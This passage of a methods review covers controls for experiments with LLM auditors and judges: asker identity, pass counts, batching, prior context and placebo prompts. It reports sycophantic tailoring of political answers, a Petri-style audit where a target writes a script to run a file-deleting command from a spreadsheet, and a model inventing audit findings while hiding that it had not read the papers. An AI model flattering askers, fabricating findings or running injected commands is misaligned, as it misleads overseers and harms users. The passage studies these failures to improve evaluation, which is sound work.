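The auditor also makes up the user, whose identity can change the answers. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put the same survey questions to six models and changed only a sentence about who was asking. They scored each answer by whether it was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers in real surveys. The results below are for the 500 most partisan questions.

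| Stated asker | Share of questions with answers closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 70–77% |
| A university researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the above |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative asker cut the share by 28 to 62 points, depending on the model. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the usual bias test is not neutral, because models answer by default as if the person asking wants a left-leaning answer. When they asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' answer 75% of the time if no asker was described, 87% if the asker was progressive and 19% if the asker was conservative.

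That explanation is plausible but uncertain. In another test, the models rated the unnamed asker's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), close to the middle. If they expect a centrist to want the Democrats' answer, they may just be treating that answer as the standard one. The sentence about the asker might also work as an instruction to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models furthest to the left at the start moved furthest to the right, but such an instruction would produce the same pattern, since those models started further from a conservative position. The researchers accept that some instruction-following probably contributes.

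They also do not claim that the left lean is an artefact. On the 30 most partisan questions, the answers hardly moved when the asker was a student, a retiree or an "ordinary American". Whichever explanation is right, if the auditor in one arm of an experiment happens to play a sceptical regulator and the auditor in the other a friendly colleague, the user's identity may account for the difference between the arms.

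### Giving the auditor the target's own predictions

An auditor can also learn about a target from the target itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* tests this by asking the target about its blind spots and breaking points before a Petri audit. The auditor reads the answers as "intelligence" and then talks with the target for up to ten turns. The target answers in a separate conversation, so it does not remember the questions during the audit, and the judge scores the audit without seeing the answers. These precautions keep the target's self-criticism out of the main score, which the reciprocity audits failed to do.

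Across 100 scenarios, the self-reports raised misbehaviour scores for some targets, but the effects were small and mostly within the margin of error, and *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* claims no clear benefit. In one extreme case, a spreadsheet row contained a command that would delete files. The target was a version of gpt-oss-20b retrained to predict its own behaviour, and its self-report listed urgency and a troubleshooting story as things that might make it run such a command. Given this report, the auditor invented a deadline and an old system that used to execute commands from spreadsheets, and the target wrote a script that would run the command. The judge scored the conversation 9 for concerning behaviour, compared with 2 when the auditor had no self-report. The original gpt-oss-20b scored 1 both times.

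A second judge, which did see the self-reports, found that the predicted failures occurred in 52% to 56% of cases for the three open models without retraining. These rates are a confounded measure of self-knowledge. The same judge found that the auditor had designed attacks around the predictions in 69% to 89% of cases, so a prediction could come true because the auditor acted on it. It would be fairer to compare each prediction with the existing transcript of the same scenario in which the auditor had no self-report.

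### Controls for conversational audits

Suppose the invoice firm uses a model to decide which suppliers to pay first, and wants to know whether it favours polite ones. The firm should score the payment order the model sets before anyone asks about it. It can run each batch twice, swapping which supplier sent the friendly emails, and compare the two orders. A judge reading one transcript could not reliably detect favouritism, because some supplier has to come first and a good reason is easy to find. Where the conduct does need a judge, such as in a coding job, the experimenter can cut the transcript at the first question about the target's motives and score anything the target says after that separately, as a self-report.

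The judge needs a definition of the behaviour, but not the result the experimenter expects or the arm a transcript comes from. The experimenter should remove the auditor's instructions and planning notes, and ask the judge to score several behaviours, only one of which is under study. This makes the hypothesis harder to guess, and the scores for the other behaviours show whether the judge reports whatever it is asked about, as auditors do when a prompt names a type of fault. The judge should also quote the action that justifies each score, so that someone can check it is an action and not an admission.

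An auditor that chooses its own questions will reveal the hypothesis in its messages, however carefully the experimenter hides it elsewhere. A fixed script works better for measurement. Every target gets the same questions, such as "How did you decide the order?", from the same kind of user, and the experimenter varies the user's identity deliberately, as Törnberg and Schimmel recommend. To test whether the model agrees with whatever it is asked, the experimenter can ask in half of the runs whether it favoured the polite supplier and in the other half whether it favoured the rude one. A model that says yes equally often to both is agreeing with the question.

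The script cannot follow up on a surprising answer and will miss behaviour that appears only under pressure. It is therefore sensible to let the auditor explore first, then write a script from what it found and run it on new conversations. The experimenter should count every attempt in those conversations, including those in which nothing happened. Slater and colleagues also advise trying several auditor models in a pilot, since changing only the auditor moved DeepSeek's reward-hacking score from 1.7 to 3.9.

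Finally, the firm should run the same script on a target that does not have the trait. It can have a simple program set the payment order by due date, place that order in the conversation as the model's own decision, and then ask the model about it. Politeness cannot have affected the order, so every admission that it did is false. An ordinary model is unsuitable as this control because it might favour polite suppliers without anyone knowing, and some models confess to habits that nobody trained into them. For comparison, the firm can instruct a second copy of the model to pay polite suppliers first. If 64 of 100 conversations with the biased copy and 58 of 100 with the unbiased one end in an admission, d′ is only 0.16. The questions would then be nearly useless for detecting favouritism, although a report on the biased copy alone would make them look fairly effective.

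## How much auditing each condition demands

The invoice firm's guide also calls for three passes through every invoice, and the extra work alone could explain its gain over the plain request. A difference in the amount of auditing is easier to overlook than a leading hint because it can arise without any mention in the prompt, for example when one arm's sessions run longer than the other's.

| What an arm has more of | How it can raise the score | How it can lower the score |
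|---|---|---|
| Steps | The auditor finds faults that need calculation or cross-checking | It reaches its step limit before the last cases |
| Explanations and fixes | Someone can test a proposed fix | The auditor objects to sound work |
| Passes | A later pass catches what an earlier one missed | Each pass adds false alarms |
| Output length | The answer has room for more findings | Replies break off or break the required format |
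| Cases per call | The auditor can compare cases | It skips cases, or lets one verdict affect the next |
| Earlier audits in the context | The auditor knows the material better | Its criterion shifts |

### Steps, explanations and fixes

Longer reasoning can improve an auditor that gets no new advice. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had models check step-by-step solutions to maths problems. When two Qwen models were allowed to reason before answering, the share of correct solutions they wrongly flagged fell from 18.5% to 6.3% for one and from 23.2% to 5.9% for the other. The models wrote about 18 times as much output. A guide that only makes the model think for longer could produce a similar gain.

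Wrong rejections also rose for models other than GPT-4o when Jin and Chen demanded explanations and fixes. Their rates for the other four models on the same HumanEval tasks also show how sensitivity and criterion changed. Each cell gives the value for the bare yes/no prompt, then the value for the prompt that also demands an explanation and a fix.

| Model | Buggy programs rejected | Correct programs rejected | d′ | c |
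|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.5% → 94.5% | 25.6% → 34.1% | 2.03 → 2.01 | −0.36 → −0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.6% → 99.4% | 26.2% → 36.0% | 2.61 → 2.86 | −0.67 → −1.07 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 93.3% → 95.1% | 35.9% → 48.8% | 1.86 → 1.69 | −0.57 → −0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% → 93.9% | 57.3% → 84.1% | 0.77 → 0.55 | −0.57 → −1.27 |

With the longer prompt, the criterion fell in all four models, but sensitivity rose only in Claude, fell in two models and stayed level in one. Claude's sensitivity rose because it missed one buggy program instead of four. A study that used only buggy programs would make the longer prompt appear to improve every model in the table. Even Mistral, which had become more accepting when it only had to explain, rejected more of the correct programs once it also had to supply a fix.

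The one real advantage of a fix is that it can be tested automatically. When a model rejected a program and offered a repair, Jin and Chen ran both versions on tests and overturned the rejection if the original passed. GPT-4o's wrong rejections on HumanEval fell from 71% to 23%. But the tests included the benchmark's own, which also determine which programs count as correct, so the check had access to part of the answer key. If only one arm gets a check like this, the experiment compares tools as well as instructions.

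A longer answer form can also change the score through formatting. In Ali (2026), *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, two open-weight models reviewed 288 proposed policy choices and filled in an audit record. A longer version of the record added one field for the total cost of the option the reviewer recommended. With the longer version, Qwen3-8B picked the best option 17 times instead of 23, and Mistral Small picked it 34 times instead of 24. Mistral's compliance with binding rules also fell from 99% to 94%.

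A program could not read 38 of Mistral's 288 longer replies. In those cases the original proposal stood, even if it broke the rule, so some of the fall in compliance may reflect bad formatting rather than bad judgment. Ali doesn't separate the two. Dropping unreadable replies without reporting it would hide the problem and remove more cases from one arm than from the other.

### More passes

Suppose the firm's auditor flags 60% of faulty invoices and 10% of clean ones on one pass, and the firm counts an invoice as flagged if any of three passes flags it. If the passes were independent, the rates would rise to 94% and 27%, and d′ would rise from 1.53 to 2.13. If every pass repeated the first, nothing would change. Real passes fall in between, because a model tends to miss the same faults and wrongly flag the same clean invoices each time.

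In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra read programs up to eight times and counted a program as flagged if any reading found a blocking fault. The general programs were short Python functions, and the faulty ones had passed the tests the auditor could see but failed hidden tests. The scientific programs were single steps of research problems. The 4.5% in the table follows from Dong's ratio of extra hits to extra false alarms.

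| Programs | Readings | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1 | 10.7% | 4.5% | 0.45 | 1.47 |
| General | 8 | 30.0% | 16.0% | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Scientific | 1 | 61.7% | 19.8% | 1.15 | 0.28 |
| Scientific | 8 | 72.8% | 36.0% | 0.97 | −0.12 |

Eight readings nearly tripled the hit rate on general programs, but d′ hardly changed. On scientific programs, d′ was, if anything, lower after eight readings. These figures are rough (the 95% interval for the 30.0% figure runs from 20% to 41%), but they are consistent with an auditor that flags more readily as it gets more chances. An arm with more passes would therefore have a higher hit rate but might be no more sensitive.

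The number of passes can also overstate how much auditing a condition received. Dong ran Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature 0, which makes a model's output nearly repeatable, and eight readings raised hits by only 1.8 points over one. GPT-5.6 Terra, whose answers varied between readings, gained 19.3 points. The models differ too, so the setting may not explain the whole gap, but eight nearly identical readings provide less auditing than eight separate audits.

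Repeated scans for security flaws show a similar pattern in individual findings. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compares models' reports with those of Snyk's own scanner over five identical runs. The models found 158 distinct flaws that the scanner also reports, and 134 of these appeared in every run. Of their 161 other reports, only 22 appeared in every run and 80 appeared in just one. An average run contains 71 of these other reports, so pooling five runs more than doubles their number, while the number of flaws that the scanner also reports can grow by at most 18%. Some of the other reports may be real flaws that Snyk's scanner misses, so this is weaker evidence about false alarms than clean cases would provide.

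In Song (2026), *More Rounds, More Noise*, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 items, each with five planted errors. On average, a single review found 2.64 of the errors and made 5.23 false reports. Adding a second review in a fresh session raised these averages to 3.10 and 9.70. Another version showed the second reviewer questions about the item and the author's answers, and told it to focus on finding new errors. That version ended with averages of 3.03 real errors and 8.47 false reports.

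Song concludes that one round is best. This depends partly on a scoring rule that counts repeated descriptions of the same error against the reviewer, which penalises any second look. Without the repeats, the share of correct reports still falls from 34% to 24% with the fresh second review, so the main finding holds. But every item had planted errors, and any report that did not match one was counted as false, so some "false" reports may have described real faults.

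A second review pass in the same session can reduce both precision and the number of errors found. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), precision fell from 26.2% after one same-session pass to 21.0% after two, and the average number of planted errors found fell from 1.4 to 1.1.

Some guides add a pass that removes findings. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) explains that precision rises if the removed findings are more likely than average to be wrong, and that the result does not show how many real faults were removed. In the invented study at the start, the guide produced 80 correct and 216 wrong flags among 1,000 files. A filter that deleted 150 wrong flags and 30 correct ones would raise precision from 27% to 43% but cut the hit rate from 80% to 50%. The experimenter therefore has to report how many of the deleted findings were real.

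### More cases per call

In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) report the most striking result on batches. They planted three errors in each of many academic papers: a misspelled word, a claim turned into its opposite, and an absurd phrase such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". Gemini 3.0 Pro then searched for them.

| Condition | Papers | Planted errors found |
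|---|---|---|
| One paper at a time | 2 | 3 of 6 |
| Small batches | 10 | 18 of 30 |
| Large batches | 48 | 4 of 144 |

In the large-batch condition, the model filled in the requested table with invented findings, complete with page numbers and supporting text, and its output did not disclose that it had failed to read the papers. The findings included a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", which appear in none of the papers but resemble the real planted phrases. Counting the findings without checking them against the papers would have made the model look like a productive auditor.

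Batch size may not be the cause, though. The researchers gave the model web addresses and asked it to fetch the papers, so a larger workload also meant more fetching, which Parekh and colleagues name as the main confound. The model found 15 of 21 errors (71%) in a small batch of seven papers, but 3% when 48 papers were split into six batches of eight. One extra paper per batch is unlikely to explain that fall. Failed downloads could explain it, as could the build-up of earlier batches if they shared a conversation. The study is good evidence that an auditor can invent convincing findings, but it used one model and one run per condition, so it can't reliably show how many cases an auditor can handle in one call.

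The effects were much milder in larger tests that supplied the text directly. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, had eight models classify 3,962 tweets in batches of 1 to 1,000. Six of the models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy up to a batch size of 100. Two small GPT-5 models lost 27 to 36 points in batches of 250 or more. Some models did better at sorting tweets by topic when the batches were larger, perhaps because seeing many tweets together made the categories clearer. Tweets are short, and auditing 100 long contracts would be much harder.

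Many verdicts can also change while accuracy stays stable. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five small open-weight models judge the same 2,000 items in different random batches of 25. On harmful comments and students' short answers, reshuffling the batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions, although the models ranked the items about as accurately as when they judged each one alone. Part of the change was systematic, since the majority verdict over fifteen random batches still disagreed with the one-at-a-time verdict on 8% to 18% of items. Reshuffling changed only 3% to 4% of decisions on an easier task, rating reviews.

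Batching can also shift a judge's threshold for answering "true". In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a small judge model was more likely to answer "true" when it assessed several criteria in one call, which raised both its hits and its false alarms. A larger judge changed much less. If a guide leads the auditor to open one file at a time while the plain request lets it open 20 at once, any of these effects could be mistaken for an effect of the guide's advice.

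### An earlier audit in the context

Mazaheri and Mazaheri's main experiment tested whether an auditor judges differently after auditing and repairing something else. They used 929 error-free solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark of maths solutions in which people had checked every step, so any error a model reported was a false alarm. The tests with an earlier exchange used 465 of these solutions. Three models judged each solution eight times under each of five wordings of the request. Within each wording, the text of the present task was identical in every arm.

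In the episode arm, the conversation opened with the model's own audit of a different solution, a request to correct that solution, and the model's correction. In the filler arm, it opened with the model restating a maths problem in its own words, in a passage about as long as the episode it replaced. The filler did not mention errors, checking or repair. The table gives changes in the false-alarm rate, in percentage points, for the main wording.

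| | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B | Ministral-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate with no earlier exchange | 18.5% | 23.2% | 69.1% |
| Filler, compared with no earlier exchange | +1.58 | −0.18 | −0.30 |
| Episode, compared with filler | −4.00 | −3.59 | −8.83 |
| Leniency prime | −4.07 | −1.76 | −13.93 |

False alarms fell in all 15 combinations of model and wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 points compared with the filler. The filler alone did little, so the presence of earlier text cannot explain the drop. The researchers could not trace the drop to one part of the episode. The content of the repair mattered for the two Qwen models, while having reported an error in the earlier solution was the larger factor for Ministral.

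The leniency prime in the last row was a sentence telling the model that such solutions rarely contain subtle errors and that reviewers get far more criticism for false alarms than for misses. It had no clear effect on the larger Qwen model (the interval for −1.76 includes zero), although a strictness prime raised false alarms by 12.28 points. An ordinary piece of earlier work thus made that model more lenient than the leniency prime did.

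Mazaheri and Mazaheri also ran 929 faulty solutions to see whether the models had become better auditors. Ministral flagged 96.9% of them with no earlier exchange and 95.7% after an episode, while its false alarms fell from 69.1% to 62.6%. Its ability to tell faulty solutions from correct ones (d′) therefore went from 1.37 to 1.40, and its criterion for flagging (c) from −1.18 to −1.02. Across the 15 combinations, the criterion always moved towards flagging less, significantly in 13, and d′ never changed significantly. But the test for d′ was only half as sensitive as the test for the criterion, and d′ rose slightly in 13 of the 15, so the results don't rule out a small improvement.

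The greater leniency happened to help because so many of Ministral's objections were baseless. One of the researchers read 50 of its false alarms and judged 41 (82%) wrong, eight defensible on a stricter reading, and one apparently a real error that the benchmark's annotators had missed. With reasoning switched on, the two Qwen models raised far fewer false alarms to begin with. The episode still removed a similar proportion of them, lowering the false-alarm rates by 1.30 and 1.10 points, and again moved c but not d′. However, balanced accuracy no longer improved.

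The study's weak point is its choice of models. Before the main experiment, the researchers tested five models with a plain restatement of the task, the leniency prime and the strictness prime, and kept those whose false-alarm rate responded to at least one. Two Gemma models did not respond and were excluded. The episode made no clear difference on one of them and significantly raised false alarms on the other, by 1.58 points. The researchers fixed the screening rule in advance and published the excluded results, but the rule selects models that are easily influenced by wording. The "15 of 15" result therefore applies to models of that sort, and three of the five models tested showed the effect.

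Telling a model about work that will follow the audit can also affect its verdicts. Mazaheri and Mazaheri told Qwen3.6-27B that it would have to repair the solution straight after the audit, either in every case or only if it reported an error. In the conditional version, it flagged about three percentage points more of the correct solutions, whereas a model trying to avoid work would have reported fewer errors.

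By contrast, *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) reports that models' judgments drifted towards the tone of the earlier conversation, and more strongly when that tone was negative. Twelve models answered yes/no questions, such as whether some code was ready for production, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts. Those verdicts were mostly "no" in one condition, mostly "yes" in another, and evenly split in a third. If so, an audit that found an error should make the auditor flag more afterwards, but episodes in which Ministral had examined a faulty solution cut its false alarms by 5.62 points more than ordinary episodes did.

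The two studies may disagree less than this suggests, because Temkit's figures do not fit the stated conclusion well. Temkit defines the score as the change in the share of "no" answers. It averaged −0.113 after a mostly negative history and −0.101 after a balanced one, so by that definition "no" became less common. In a separate measurement on two of the models, the probability of "yes" to the code question also rose after either kind of history. If the definition is right, a run of earlier verdicts made the models more approving whatever the verdicts were, which is close to what Mazaheri and Mazaheri found. Temkit reads the negative scores as a shift towards "no", so either the definition or that reading must be wrong.

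The size of the drift is more certain than its direction. The most common answer changed in 15.3% of the combinations of model, question and history, and answers moved about twice as much on questions where a model had wavered from the start. An auditor that works through 200 invoices in one conversation is therefore doing a different task from one that gets a new conversation for each invoice.

### Controls for practice intensity

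The basic control is to give every arm the same number of calls, passes and cases per call, the same token limit, the same sampling settings and the same answer form. Equal limits do not guarantee equal work, because an auditor given a plain request may stop after using a tenth of its allowance. The experimenter should log the tokens, steps and passes that each arm actually uses, and add an arm that combines the plain request with a bare instruction, such as "go through every invoice three times", to match the effort the guide produces.

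The limit also has to be high enough for the arm with the longest replies, or cut-off replies will count against that arm. Even with a high limit, some of Mazaheri and Mazaheri's runs with reasoning broke off, and the missing replies were not a random sample. The experimenter should report unfinished and unreadable replies for each arm and check whether counting them as misses changes the result.

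If a guide works by persuading the auditor to look harder, equal budgets remove a real benefit from the comparison. That benefit matters to a firm deciding whether to adopt the guide, but the firm would also want to know whether adding one sentence to the plain request would do the same. Testing the auditor with and without the guide at each number of passes answers both questions. In this invented example, each cell gives the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

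| | One pass | Three passes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 60% and 10% | 78% and 22% |
| With the guide | 62% and 11% | 80% and 24% |

The guide with its three passes raises the hit rate by 20 points over the plain request with one pass. With the number of passes held equal, the guide adds only two points of hits and one or two points of false alarms, so nearly all of the gain comes from the extra passes. Since d′ stays between 1.53 and 1.55 in all four conditions, even that gain comes from a lower criterion.

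Two levels may not be enough, because effects of practice can level off early or appear suddenly. A dose ladder runs every arm at several levels, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 passes, or 1, 10, 100 and 250 cases per call. Temkit found about the same drift after 5 earlier verdicts as after 50, so comparing only those two levels would suggest that earlier verdicts have no effect. The ladder therefore needs a level with no earlier verdicts. Its top level should exceed the workload the auditor will face in practice, because Pipal and colleagues would have missed the collapse of the two GPT-5 models if they had stopped at 100 tweets. If the guide is better at every level, unequal effort is unlikely to explain its advantage.

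Adding filler work to the condition that does less auditing, so that both are the same size, separates the effect of auditing more from the effect of reading or writing more. Pipal and colleagues, for example, found that accuracy fell when they asked for 25 classifications per tweet in one prompt instead of four. When they padded the four-classification prompt with background text to the same length, accuracy did not change, so the loss came from the extra decisions rather than the extra length.

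For the firm, the inert version of a second and third pass might be summarising two pages about shipping routes. Copying out the invoice totals would be a poor choice, since copying a figure can expose a mistake in it. Even inert work usually has some effect. The filler raised one Qwen model's false alarms by 1.58 points, and Temkit's trivia questions moved Llama 3.2 3B's verdicts by 18 points, compared with 45 for a balanced history of earlier verdicts. Comparison with an arm that has no added work shows how large this side effect is.

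The experimenter can start a new session for each case so that earlier audits don't affect the comparison. Xie and Alanwar recommend this for ambiguous items and note that reusing the stored computation for the shared instructions avoids most of the extra cost. If the firm must use batches, each arm should get the same invoices in the same groups and order, and the experimenter should repeat the study with several random groupings.

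Finally, the experimenter should compare arms at the same amount of work and report how many extra hits and false alarms each further reading brings. A simple average per reading is misleading because returns diminish. Dong's auditor found 10.7% of the faulty general programs in one reading and 30.0% in eight, or 3.8 points per reading, so the same auditor looks almost three times as efficient with one reading as with eight. The eighth reading added 1.9 points of hits, and throughout the series each extra point of false alarms came with about 1.7 points of hits. The firm can use these figures to decide how many readings are worth running.

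## Placebo documents

Even when every arm gets the same passes, calls and output limits, an auditor with a guide gets more than the guide's advice. Suppose the invoice firm's guide runs to 3,000 words. The auditor also gets a long text, a set of headings, some forty instructions and a stern tone, and any of these could change its verdicts even if the advice about invoices were useless. The difference between the scores with and without the guide combines the effects of the advice and these other features, so a gain shows only that something about the guide helped.

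Drug trials deal with this problem by giving the comparison group an inert pill. The equivalent for a prompt is a placebo document, which copies everything about the tested document except the content under test. A placebo document is harder to make than an inert pill because any text a language model reads can affect its answers, and because a guide has several parts that an experimenter might want to hold fixed.

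| Placebo | What the invoice firm would give the auditor | The explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| General text of equal length | General advice on office work, in the guide's format and tone | Any long, serious document helps |
| Headings without procedure | The guide's headings with nothing beneath them | The structure helps, whatever the text under it |
| Shuffled content | Notes on each invoice, attached to the wrong invoices | Notes help by being there, right or wrong |
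| Opposite guide | A guide in the same style for confirming that invoices are in order | Any confident method helps, whichever way it points |
| Trivial rule | A ban on words such as "very" in the auditor's report | Any extra rule makes the auditor more careful |

### Building each kind

The experimenter writes the placebo by keeping the guide's outline and replacing each instruction with one that has no bearing on finding faults, such as "write all dates in the same format". The placebo should have the same number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads, as the guide. It is harder to decide whether to include common-sense advice. A placebo that tells the auditor to work carefully and recheck its sums tests whether the guide beats ordinary good advice, while one about filing and date formats tests whether it beats irrelevant text. A guide could easily beat irrelevant text but not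 ordinary good advice.

Headings in an audit guide usually convey information. If they read "Duplicate payments" and "Currency conversions", the headings-only version is a checklist and will prime the auditor as any list of faults does. It is then a good control for the text beneath the headings but a poor one for the whole guide.

Shuffling suits documents whose content belongs to particular cases, such as a note on each invoice. The experimenter reassigns the notes at random so that no invoice keeps its own. Across the whole arm, the auditor still reads exactly the same words as it would with the right notes, which no rewritten text can match. But notes about the wrong invoice may mislead the auditor, so a gap between real and shuffled notes could mean that the real ones helped or that the shuffled ones did harm. An arm with blank notes distinguishes the two explanations. Liu and Gao used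 a milder version of this control, with accurate but irrelevant notes about operations that the patch had not touched.

An opposite guide can also lower scores. If it lowers them by ten points and the tested guide has no effect, the two will still be ten points apart, so the experimenter should compare each with the plain request. In studies of auditors, a guide that encourages suspicion and one that encourages confirmation will probably shift the criterion in opposite directions. The first would then produce a much higher hit rate even if neither guide changed sensitivity.

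Sometimes the tested part is only a sentence. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) examines whether models solve problems better when the prompt states a condition that it otherwise only implies. The control puts a neutral sentence of similar length and form in the same position. Different problems get different neutral sentences, so the result doesn't depend on the peculiarities of any one sentence. A firm testing a whole guide could write three or four placebos instead of one for the same reason.

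### A coding guide and its placebos

The fullest set of placebos comes from a study of code writing, not auditing. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (İşcan, 2026) tested a coding guide that draws on Karl Popper's view that a theory earns credit by surviving serious attempts to refute it. The guide tells a model to treat its program as a conjecture, design severe tests that could break it, score their severity, and revise before answering. İşcan published the hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the corresponding data.

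The main experiment compared four prompts: V was the plain task, L had the guide's headings without the procedures under them, P was a placebo of general best-practice advice matched to the guide's length, and F was the full guide. L − V measures the effect of adding the headings to a plain request, F − L measures the effect of adding the text under them, and F − P shows whether the guide works better than general advice of the same length. İşcan warns against reading F − L as the effect of Popper's vocabulary, because F is also longer than L and contains far more instructions.

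The programming tasks came from HumanEval+, which extends HumanEval to an average of 764 automatic tests per task. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, so the score didn't depend on a judge's opinion. The table gives differences in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Contrast | Claude Sonnet 4.6, one attempt | Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, best of eight |
|---|---|---|
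| F − V | +0.6 (−1.8 to +3.1) | +22.0 (+14.0 to +29.9) |
| L − V | +0.6 (−1.2 to +3.1) | +22.0 |
| F − L | 0.0 (−2.5 to +2.5) | 0.0 (−6.1 to +6.1) |
| F − P | −1.2 (−3.7 to +1.2) | +2.4 (−4.3 to +9.2) |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 95.1% of the tasks with the plain request, 95.7% with the headings, 95.7% with the full guide and 96.9% with the placebo. These results reveal little about the guide because Sonnet already solved 155 of 163 tasks with the plain request. Even a perfect score would have been a gain of only 4.9 points, and İşcan's registered hypothesis was a gain of at least 5. Every interval in that column also fits inside the 5-point margin that İşcan had set for calling two prompts equivalent, but the high baseline left the guide little room to exceed the margin's upper limit. In an earlier pilot, the guide scored 14 points higher than the plain request, a difference of one task out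 of seven.

The second model has only half a billion parameters and had plenty of room to improve. It wrote eight programs for each of 164 tasks, and a task counted as solved if any of the eight passed. The score was 34.8% with the plain request, 56.7% with the full guide, 56.7% with the headings alone, and 54.3% with the placebo. Without the last two arms, the 22-point gain would have been credited to Popper's ideas. The model solved 93 tasks with the guide and 93 with the headings, including 12 in each case that it missed in the other.

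So most of the gain came from something all three documents share. İşcan calls it structure, which may be right, although the placebo had no Popperian headings. Another possibility is that a long prompt about coding got the small model to answer in a usable form. The scoring program fails any reply from which it cannot extract a function, and İşcan has not yet published a breakdown of the failures. On the first attempt alone, the model solved 5.5% of the tasks with the plain request and 37.2% with the full guide, an even larger gap, but İşcan did not collect first-attempt scores for the headings or the placebo, so nobody can yet tell how much of that gain came from form and how much from content.

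The guide also had less chance to work than its text suggests, because it tells the model to rely on test runners and similar tools, but the small model wrote each program in one go.

Before the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded outputs on a 20-point rubric, and the guide appeared to work very well. The average score was 4.6 for the plain request, 9.1 with the headings, 13.2 with a numbered procedure added, 14.0 with a formula for severity, and 14.4 with the full guide. İşcan then gave the judge a fake output that contained only the severity labels. It got 10 points, more than the 9.1 average for real outputs written with the headings alone. The judge agreed with its own repeated scores at 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so grading everything twice would not have exposed the problem.

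The design and the warning about judges also apply to auditing. A judge that scores audit reports for rigour may reward a report for using the guide's terms. Matching findings against planted faults serves the same purpose in an audit as the automatic tests did for the programs. The numbers do not apply to auditing, and neither does the conclusion that the content added nothing. An audit guide can contain facts that the auditor lacks, such as the firm's approval limits, while a general method of thinking contains no facts that a programming task needs. An audit guide and its placebo also have to be compared on both false alarms and hits. Pooling eight audits adds false alarms, unlike taking the best of eight tested programs.

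In a part of the study that resembles auditing, the small model used the guide's rubric to choose the best of its eight programs. Its choices passed the tests 25.6% of the time, compared with 26.8% for random choices. In 60% of the tasks, it gave its top rating to the same position in the list. The rubric did not turn this very weak model into a useful reviewer, but a stronger model might do better, and the study had no placebo rubric. İşcan also wrote an opposite guide, which tells the model to look for confirmation, but never tested the programs written with it.

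### Error reports and explanations

A guide is the same for every case, but much of what an auditor reads is about one case. For that material, shuffled or emptied content makes the better placebo. A later study, *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026), tested whether a small model repairs its programs better when it is told what went wrong. The test set had 40 tasks that a model with 1.5 billion parameters tended to fail, and each arm got four attempts per task.

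| Prompt for the attempts | Tasks solved, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Same layout, with the error facts emptied out | 12 |
| Real error information | 10 |
| Error information from a different task | 8 |
| Baseline | 7 |

Real error information looks mildly useful compared with the baseline, but it seems to add nothing over the emptied version. Similarly, in an earlier pilot on 69 tasks, real feedback led to six more solved tasks than blind retries but only one more than the placebo. İşcan also supplied the error information through training, using 1,964 examples that each paired a failed program with its errors. A second copy of the model was trained on the same examples with the errors shuffled between tasks. The copy trained on the correct pairs solved 8 tasks, the copy trained on the shuffled pairs solved 10, and the untrained model solved 8.

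"Solved" here means that a program passed the designated public tests. The hidden tests were to be run only if this screen succeeded, so some of these programs may be wrong. The counts are also far too small to show that the placebo was better.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to auditing, because its models judged how far to trust another model's output. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 saw 60 forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, along with the inputs, each input's contribution and the forecasting model's general accuracy. They estimated which of four size classes each forecast's error fell into and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In some arms, they also saw a fluent written explanation of the forecast. In the placebo arm, the explanation belonged to a different forecast.

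| Explanation shown | Correct class | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Written for another forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |
| Written for this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |

The explanations did not clearly help the judges, but they made them slightly more confident. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of the text, not its content, raised their confidence. The data partly support this, since wrong explanations raised confidence about two thirds as much as real ones, but the conclusion is a bit too firm. The rise was significant for real explanations (p = 0.002) and narrowly missed significance for wrong ones (p = 0.051). The difference between the two rises was not significant (p = 0.12), but the content may still have contributed.

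In the last experiment, the judges had to say whether each forecast was reliable, and some forecasts rested on corrupted inputs. Explanations cut the share of corrupted forecasts that the judges flagged from 30% to 15%. Lukassen and colleagues rightly call this false reassurance, but flags on sound forecasts also fell, from 5.0% to 1.7%. By the usual formulas, d′ hardly moved (1.12 without explanations, 1.09 with them), while c rose from 1.08 to 1.58, which means the judges had become more reluctant to flag anything. This was the only task where explanations clearly changed the verdicts, but it had no placebo arm, so it can't show whether an explanation of some other forecast would have reassured the judges just as much.

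### How placebos fail

A text meant to be inert may turn out to have an effect, as Mazaheri and Mazaheri's filler conversation slightly did for one model. The best example is Jehu-Appiah's *Trivial Vocabulary Bans Improve LLM Reasoning More Than Deep Linguistic Constraints* (2026). An earlier paper had reported that forbidding a model to use the verb "to be" changed its reasoning, supposedly by forcing it to think in more explicit terms. The new study added a control that was expected to have no effect, a ban on 20 filler words such as "very" and "really". Six models answered 130 reasoning questions, four times each under every condition.

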